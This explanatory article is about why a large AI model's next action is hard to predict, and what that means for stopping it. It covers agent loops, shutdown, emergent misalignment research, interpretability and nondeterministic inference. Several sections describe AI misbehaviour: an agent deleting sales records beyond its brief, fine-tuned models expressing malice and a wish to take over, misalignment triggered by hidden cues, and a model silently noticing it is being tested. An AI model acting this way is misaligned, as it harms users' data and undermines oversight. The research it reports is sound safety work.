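# Why Developers Cannot Always Predict a Large AI Model's Next Action, and What That Means for Shutting It Down

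## What it means to predict an action and to shut a model down

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They can often say how a model will behave on average over thousands of uses, but they are much worse at predicting its next action. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Conventional software is rarely unpredictable in this way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Microsoft Word does what its engineers built it to do, whereas even experts cannot explain exactly why a language model picks one word over another.

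The fact that developers cannot always predict a model's actions matters most in practice when somebody needs to stop the model. A person who cannot foresee a harmful action, and so stop the model beforehand, has to notice the trouble and act in time or set things up so that the action cannot take effect. The issue stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

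### From weights to tokens to actions

Suppose a retailer connects a coding agent to its database. An employee asks the agent to speed up the monthly sales report, which takes ten minutes to load.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles work of this kind. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine the agent is working on, and the employee's message. Software converts this text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process, which is all a language model does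 on its own.

A model acts by producing tokens that spell out a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. An agent is a model in such a loop, and a run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Bolin notes that a single turn of the conversation can include hundreds of tool calls. The employee who asked for a faster report may therefore see one closing message after a long series of actions that nobody watched.

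In the retailer's case, the agent might first open the report's code and find a slow query. It looks at the sales table, which has forty million rows. It then tries to build an index, a lookup structure that speeds up searches, but the database returns an error because the disk is full. The agent could plausibly tell the employee about the disk, build a smaller index, or delete old sales records to make room, and no programmer wrote a rule for this situation.

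Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a notation for this loop in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*. At step *t* the agent has a history *hₜ*, everything it has received and done so far. It draws an action *aₜ* from a probability distribution π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) that the weights determine. The environment then returns an observation *oₜ₊₁*, drawn from an unknown distribution *P*, and the action and observation are added to the history. A forecaster therefore does not know which action will be drawn, or which observations later histories will contain, because those observations do not exist yet. When the employee pressed Enter, predicting whether the agent would delete records would also have required predicting the full disk.

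Even the existing history can be hard to inspect. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. The model's next action depends on this list, including one encrypted item that the user cannot read.

### Capability, frequency and the next action

When the disk error occurs, the retailer's safety team could ask whether the agent can write a command that deletes old records, how often it deletes records without permission over a thousand runs, or whether it is about to delete them in this run. People tend to use "predict" for all three, but the evidence for each is very different.

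*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally draws the usual distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Capability tests can rule out some actions, since a model that cannot write a deletion command will not delete anything that way, but they rule out very little for a competent coding agent.

An agent's propensity to do something is how often it does it, and aggregate prediction means forecasting that frequency over many runs. Researchers have had some success at this. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to make claims beyond the model's knowledge. In their mathematics, more ability always raises the chance of success, while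 a tendency helps only within a certain range. For example, one item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model that is too cautious or too reckless chooses wrongly. Tendencies that the team estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The team deliberately used easy multiple-choice questions to limit the influence of ability. The result is therefore good evidence that tendencies can be measured and carry over to new questions, but weaker evidence about an agent forty steps into a job on a live database.

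Aggregate figures are still useful. If the retailer's agent deleted records without permission in 2 of 1,000 test runs, and if live work resembled the tests, then about 20 of 10,000 live runs would include such a deletion. A manager can use that estimate to decide whether to deploy the agent and how many backups to keep, but not to identify which runs will include a deletion.

A forecast can be more specific than an average success rate without predicting each action. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads, so a passenger who looks at the route can tell fairly well whether to get in. Others have no such simple pattern, so the average is nearly the only guide. The paper argues that developers should aim to forecast whether a given case will turn out well, because anticipating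 every step is impractical and perhaps undesirable, given that people use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. Even forecasting single outcomes is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an exercise by Nicholas Carlini in which people's guesses about whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, would succeed at a task were only marginally better than chance.

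Action-level prediction, saying in advance which specific action a model will take in a specific situation, is harder still. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports both aggregate and action-level results from the same data, the records of ten coding agents repairing software. The agents have strong habits, and a classifier identified the right agent from the pattern of actions alone 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Predicting the next action in a run was much less accurate. For the open-ended agents, in which the model chooses each step, accuracy was between 46% and 61%.

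Those results include Claude 3.5 in two different harnesses. The predictor got the model's next action right 50% of the time in an open-ended harness and 82% of the time in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed routine of finding the fault, patching it and testing the patch. So an agent's predictability depends on the harness as well as the model's weights, and a developer can increase it somewhat by giving the model fewer choices.

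The accuracy figures make prediction look easier than it is, because Oderinwale's predictor had to name only a type of action, such as reading a file, editing or running a test. In the retailer's database, a harmless lookup and a command that erases four years of sales could both count as "run a database command". Errors also accumulate over a run. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent (a simplification), the chance of predicting ten in a row correctly is about 0.6%. However, the agents in the study used models from 2023 to 2025 and the predictor was fairly simple, so a better one might well be more accurate, though it is unclear by how much.

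Developers sometimes need to predict the specific action an AI system will take, not only the goal it will pursue. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose developers did not know what move it would make on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. That was enough for chess, because every legal move is harmless. The retailer needs to know more, because a forecast that the agent would meet the employee's request would be correct even if the agent made the report load quickly by erasing most of the sales table.

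### What a shutdown ends, and what it leaves running

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines control of an AI system as the ability to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. "Stop" here can mean several actions that differ greatly in scope.

The smallest shutdown halts one run. The employee closes the program, and work on the sales report stops. The weights have not changed, so a later run starts with the same tendencies. A wider shutdown stops the whole agent. The retailer ends all the agent's runs and cancels its database password. The developer can go further and withdraw the service, refusing all requests to that model, which halts every customer's agents that rely on it. The widest shutdown reaches every copy of the weights, including those on partners' servers, in backups and, if the developer has published them, on the machines of people who downloaded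 them.

How the loop is built affects who can do which of these. Codex's harness runs on the user's computer and sends requests over a network to a server that runs the model. The user can kill the harness, and whoever operates the server can stop answering its requests. But Bolin explains that the harness will work with any server that follows the same interface. Withdrawing the service therefore stops one model but leaves a working harness that its owner can connect to another. A command that a tool has already started may also keep running after the harness has been killed and the server has stopped answering.

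A good stop ends the system's activity and leaves things in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing further harm. Suppose the retailer's agent is moving old records to an archive in batches. If it copies each batch before deleting the originals, an interruption can leave some records in two places, which is a nuisance. If it deletes the originals first and holds the batch in temporary memory, an interruption can destroy the records. Database transactions partly solve this by grouping commands so that either all take effect or none do. Other actions, such as emailing 50,000 customers, cannot be rolled back. A halt can also cause damage itself, for instance by leaving the sales table locked so that the shop cannot take orders.

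### Stopping on a forecast and stopping on an observation

A safety team can stop an agent because it expects a harmful action, or because it has detected one. These make quite different demands.

If the team shuts the model down because of a forecast, it acts before the harmful action and can in principle prevent all of the damage, but only if the forecast is right. If the forecast misses the deletion, the deletion goes ahead, and if the forecast is a false alarm, the retailer loses a run that would have done no harm. The team can't use an aggregate rate to pick out this run from the other 9,999, so it needs something close to action-level prediction, which is the kind developers are worst at.

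Stopping a model in response to something observed does not require predicting what it will do. A person or a monitor (a program that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm) detects that records are disappearing and cuts the agent off. But the stop has to come in time. If erasing the table takes two seconds and the alarm takes thirty, the stop is useless, however accurate the alarm is.

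The loop does provide one good opportunity to inspect an action before it happens, because the model only requests a tool call and the harness carries it out. Between those two steps, the request is plain text, and a gate, a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, can hold a deletion command until a person approves it. This requires no prediction because the request already exists, but the gate must still identify it as dangerous.

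Many real cases look like a mixture of observation and prediction. They can be classified by which claim must be true for the stop to be justified. Suppose the agent opens a file containing the administrator's password after the disk error, and the team halts it. If opening the file was against the rules, the team acted on an observation and was right whatever the agent would have done next. If the agent was allowed to open the file, the team acted on a guess about its next step and may have been wrong.

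### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The problem predates today's large AI models. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener, after Alan Turing, among the early computer scientists who warned of such risks. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener made two observations about learning machines and combined them.

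One of Wiener's points was that such machines do things their makers did not foresee. His main example was an IBM checkers program. It weighed features of the board and used the record of past games to adjust how much each one counted. After ten to twenty hours of playing and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought this disproved the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He allowed that people might work out what any machine was doing "sooner or later", but perhaps not in less time than the machine took to do it.

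Wiener also observed that people may react too slowly to stop a machine, just as a driver who brakes too late hits the wall even though the brakes work. People act on feedback, he argued, and being able to change a machine's course is useless without knowing when to do it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they get no signals about where their limbs are. If a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". People can manage a fast machine if they know what it will do, and a surprising one if it is slow or they can undo its mistakes. Wiener worried about actions that are surprising, fast and irrevocable, and in that case he advised being quite sure beforehand of the purpose put into the machine.

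Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* both reprint. He argued that a machine has no will and, "Wiener to the contrary", puts out only what has been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

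Samuel may have been right about where his own program's behaviour came from, but that does not answer Wiener's concern, which was whether anyone can tell what a machine will do in time to step in. A program can follow its author's rules exactly while its author has no idea what it will do next. Samuel was in a good position to know this, since his program learned to play far better than he did. His description fits a language model even less well, because its programmers write the training procedure and not the rules that training produces.

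Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and Wiener's later writing on automation almost paranoid (Samuel, 1981). In the same drafts, he wrote that the computer was a million times as fast as the brain, which was half of Wiener's argument.

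## Why knowing how a model was trained does not tell its makers what it will do

The developers of a large AI model can list what they put into it: a network design, a collection of text, a rule for scoring predictions and, later, example replies and rewards. Samuel held that a machine puts out only what people have put into it, but this list does not include the model's behaviour. Training produces that behaviour, and developers learn what the model does largely by trying it out.

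### What developers choose and what training fills in

Training starts with a network whose weights are random numbers. The developer feeds it text, and the network predicts each next token. The scoring rule, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 50% produces a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% produces a loss of 4.6. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, engineers know the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but they do not understand why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

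Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring sequences of tokens more probable. The grader can give a single score for the whole attempt. If the developer of the retailer's coding agent trained it this way, an attempt with two hundred actions might have earned the top score because the report loaded quickly at the end. The algorithm would have made all two hundred actions somewhat more likely, including any careless ones.

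In the law paper *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane traces an AI system's decision to a mixture of its inputs, its training data, the resulting weights, the network's design, the objective and any safety checks the developer added. Rane thinks that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even the car's creators probably could not say exactly what went wrong.

### The same record fits many behaviours

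Suppose the developer trained the coding agent on 100,000 tasks in disposable copies of databases, and the disk never filled up in any of them. When the retailer's disk fills up, one possible agent would delete whatever is largest, while another would delete only what the user has named. Both would have earned the same reward on every training task, so the developer cannot tell from the training record which one it has.

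Supervised fine-tuning leaves the same gap. If the record consists of histories *hᵢ* and the actions *aᵢ* that the developer wants after them, training minimises −Σ ln π(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*), and the sum covers only the histories in the record. Two models that assign the same probabilities to those actions have the same loss, even if they would act differently after other histories. The outcome is not arbitrary, because the training algorithm reaches some solutions more easily than others. But developers would need to know these tendencies in detail to predict which model they will get.

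In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. On a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking, the model gave no misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers, and it matched the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. The team then reworded the questions. The model behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Mentioning the maritime industry in a question about making money quickly raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 4.3%.

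Someone who read the recipes beforehand might well have guessed that the model would poison a fish stew. Its malice towards a bored angler would have been much harder to predict, and a developer who ran only the standard questions would have seen no sign of either.

### What scaling laws forecast

Developers can forecast one result of training, the average loss, very well. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes how the loss on text held back from training follows a power law in the amount of computation, the number of weights and the number of training tokens. A simple version is *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is computation, and researchers fit *a* and *b* to small models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computation would multiply the loss by about 0.89. A developer can train a few small models and use the fitted curve to predict the loss of a far more expensive one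 before paying for it.

Developers can forecast a model's average loss partly because it covers so many tokens, but for the same reason it reveals little about any one behaviour. Suppose one token in ten million belongs to a destructive database command. If the model's loss on those tokens rose by 5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to below 1%, the average would rise by 0.0000005, too little to show on any scaling curve.

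Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that predictable improvement encourages companies to build ever larger models, but that the effects of releasing them are hard to anticipate because particular abilities and outputs are unpredictable. In the same year, other researchers described "emergent" abilities, which small models all lacked and larger ones suddenly had. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to forecast because performance looks the same at all the smaller scales, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

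Critics, notably Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, replied that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and only a perfect answer counts. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores about 0.1%. At 80% it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The score leaps even though the skill improves steadily, and partial credit would remove most of the leap.

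The critics were partly right. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen scores remove some of the irregularity, but on some tasks performance still falls with scale, or falls and then recovers. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend. *Capability Salience Vector*, however, cites work from 2024 in which scores on two large test collections followed a predictable S-shaped curve, with smaller prediction errors as researchers included more models. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their developers trained them on the same data, even when nobody could have named those abilities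 in advance.

A developer in 2026 can forecast how well its next model will predict text and, for some tests, roughly how it will score. These forecasts don't cover what the model will tend to do with its abilities, and the best-known experiment on that question surprised the people who ran it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not mention them. When the team then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, add that it expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, and that the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley's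 team named the effect emergent misalignment.

The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is probably fairer.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control experiments, where the team trained models on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Neither fine-tuning nor flawed code was therefore enough to cause the effect. It seemed to depend on the assistant in the examples harming users without telling them.

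*Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's account of the discovery, is the best available record of what the researchers expected. They were studying whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so. Betley also asked the model how aligned it was with human values, and was surprised when it rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested checking whether it really was misaligned. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one of the replies was plainly malicious. The final version of that question gets a malicious reply only about 5% of the time. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, and Betley thinks the team would quite likely have missed it. He attributes the discovery largely to luck. The researchers had chosen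 all the training data themselves and still did not foresee the result.

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect and proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model received only scores, not examples of bad behaviour.

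To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the internal activity of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character, including villains, in its first round of training. Fine-tuning on bad code then strengthens a villain, because that makes bad code more probable, and the model takes on the villain's other habits too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

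Schreiber and Goldstein later tested GPT-4o again, along with 12 open models. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) but not with another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment scores between training on secure and insecure code was 0.99 on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Some of that difference may be measurement noise, but the data and objective were the same for both seeds, so a developer who knew them would still not have known which result to expect.

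Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable artefact of too much training. Early stopping can help with a problem developers already know about, but they must know what to test for in order to know when to stop. It may also be only a partial fix, since under adversarial prompts one of the two badly affected models behaved much the same whether or not they had stopped its training early.

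Later work has also made it less clear that harmful intent in the training data causes the misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Another team had found 4.0% with insecure code. Teams use different graders and thresholds, so small differences between these rates mean little, but finding similar rates with harmless data weakens the original interpretation. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, have since found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control's data does give misaligned answers when the questions contain cues from the training prompts. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less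 than 0.4% of the standard questions, but this rose to 25% when it was asked to format its answers as a Python string.

### Forecasting side effects from the data

Researchers now try to predict such side effects before training, with some success. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that takes a fraction of the computing time of a training run. In one test, it forecast that a model would show an unintended behaviour 23% of the time, but the actual figure after training was 63%. The forecast was still in the right direction, whereas searching the data for keywords or related meanings gave a forecast of zero. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this task, concludes that many failures look predictable but that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide developers' choice of data.

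Human intuition is a poor guide to how training will change a model's behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) collects cases with opposite results. Training models to be warmer made them sycophantic and much less accurate, while training on certain other good traits improved behaviour broadly.

Researchers are starting to find regularities in how models behave after training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that after training on medical questions, a model's rate of unsafe medical answers tracks its rate of unsafe answers about home repairs, and that roughly the same relationship holds across different models. A developer could use the medical rate to estimate the home repair rate, but such predictions describe how often a model gives unsafe answers overall, not which answer it will give next.

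### What interpretability can read

A developer might try to look inside the finished model instead of relying on its training record. Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activity produces its output, made a good deal of progress in 2026.

For years researchers considered individual neurons, the small arithmetic units in a network, nearly impossible to interpret because one neuron would respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's writer, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

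In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

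*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), calls neurons "predictable", but it predicts when a neuron will fire, not what the model will do. To predict an action, a forecaster would have to know how a great many neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The forecaster would also need the input, which does not exist yet for an agent's later steps.

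Other methods can reveal things about a model that its output does not show. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model registered some situations as tests without saying so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that examining neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though classifiers trained on labelled examples are usually better at detecting harmful text.

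Research on emergent misalignment comes closest to giving advance warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in those tests when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Both results concern what a model is inclined to do, and a developer could reasonably delay a release because of them. Neither study tried to predict a harmful action in a particular run.

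Researchers can also read too much into such signals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments are more convincing than most because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change with it.

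Large laboratories have scaled back their aim of fully understanding their models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour, tracing its causes afterwards and anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment. Anticipating these effects has been an aim of the field from early on, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, and researchers are still working towards it.

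### Relying on things nobody fully understands

An engineer might reply that this is normal. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and employers hire people without understanding how their brains work. People can rely on something they do not understand if it has a good enough record. The aspirin case suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went too far when he called the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

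It is hard to know how far a model's record applies to new situations. One aspirin tablet is chemically the same as the next, and doctors know roughly what range of patients and doses their experience covers. Nobody knows the equivalent range for a coding agent, and the fish recipes show that a change of topic can be enough to take a model outside it. Developers also fine-tune and replace their models often, and one version's record may not apply to the next. Rane argues that people draw on a shared biology, upbringing and culture when they judge what an employee will do. They tend to apply the same instincts to a fluent model, where those instincts are unreliable.

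The objection is right that safe use does not require full understanding. But engineers who cannot predict when a part will fail usually limit the damage the failure can cause. An electrician fits a fuse without knowing which appliance will go wrong. The retailer could similarly give the coding agent an account that does not have permission to delete sales records.

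## Why running a copy first does not reveal the next action

Developers who cannot work out a model's next action from its weights can still run a copy of the model, because a model is a file that they can copy as many times as the hardware allows. The obvious test of whether the retailer's coding agent will delete sales records is to give a second copy the same job and watch what it does.

Running a copy first would reveal the next action if the copy always did what the original does. For that, the copy needs the same input, the same random draws, the same arithmetic and the same responses from the outside world. A developer can record the input, as long as the record covers the whole history and not only the employee's request. If a standing instruction contains today's date, for example, the tokens the model reads change each day. The developer can also fix the random draws and, by accepting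 a slower model, the arithmetic, but cannot give the copy the outside world's responses before they arrive.

### Sampling and temperature

Drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities is called sampling. The probabilities come from scores, called logits, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

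*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

Suppose the retailer's agent has just received the disk error, and only three tokens could plausibly begin its next step. Their probabilities might be:

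| Next token | What the agent goes on to do | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | Reports the full disk to the employee | 100% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| Build | Builds a smaller index | 0% | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| Delete | Deletes old sales records | 0% | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |

At a temperature of 1, two independent draws pick the same token only 55.5% of the time (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²). If the live run will draw "Delete", a single copy will miss it 95% of the time. About 50 of a thousand copies would draw "Delete", which is enough to estimate the rate but not to predict the live run's draw.

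The draws are not truly random. A generator produces them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. A developer with its own servers can therefore repeat them, but its customers often can't. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, marks the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out the temperature setting for those models.

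Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but can also change how well the agent works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. In one harness, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. A developer who tests a model like DeepSWE-preview at zero and deploys it at 1 is effectively testing a different agent.

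### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Even with no random draw, the same input often gives different outputs on different runs because of how computers add.

Computers store most numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model does billions of additions for each token, and their order affects the last digits of the scores.

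The order of addition can depend on other people's requests, because a server handles requests in batches to keep its processors busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a chip with two processors has to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request. If that request is alone, the chip splits the work and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The same request from the retailer may therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is also handling three requests from other people.

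At temperature zero, such a small difference changes which token the model picks only when the top two are almost tied. But a long answer has many tokens where this can happen, and once one changes, the model computes every later token from the changed text.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

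The server running a language model is deterministic as a whole, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but no single customer controls or even sees the other requests. Many people had blamed differences between repeated runs on parallel hardware, where processors finish in an unpredictable order and the computer adds their results as they come in. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, still gives a version of this explanation and adds that deep networks amplify the resulting noise. Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models rarely add numbers this way when producing text. A graphics processor that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

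The team's fix supports this explanation. They rewrote the arithmetic routines to keep the order of addition the same regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement.

A developer who makes a copy also has to match the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers. It found the problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

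### What exact arithmetic costs in 2026

Serving software now offers the fix as an option. SGLang, a widely used open program for running models, added a deterministic mode in September 2025 (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). vLLM, a similar program, has an equivalent mode that is still in beta. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, lists the supported hardware and models and warns that the mode may be slower.

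These modes work better on some models than on others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave each system the same tokens under different conditions and checked whether the scores matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, one version of the mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons that varied the batch. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token, so the text would differ less often than the scores did. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a machine-checked proof that its scheduling and caching do not affect the scores, and it matched in all 5,488 tests.

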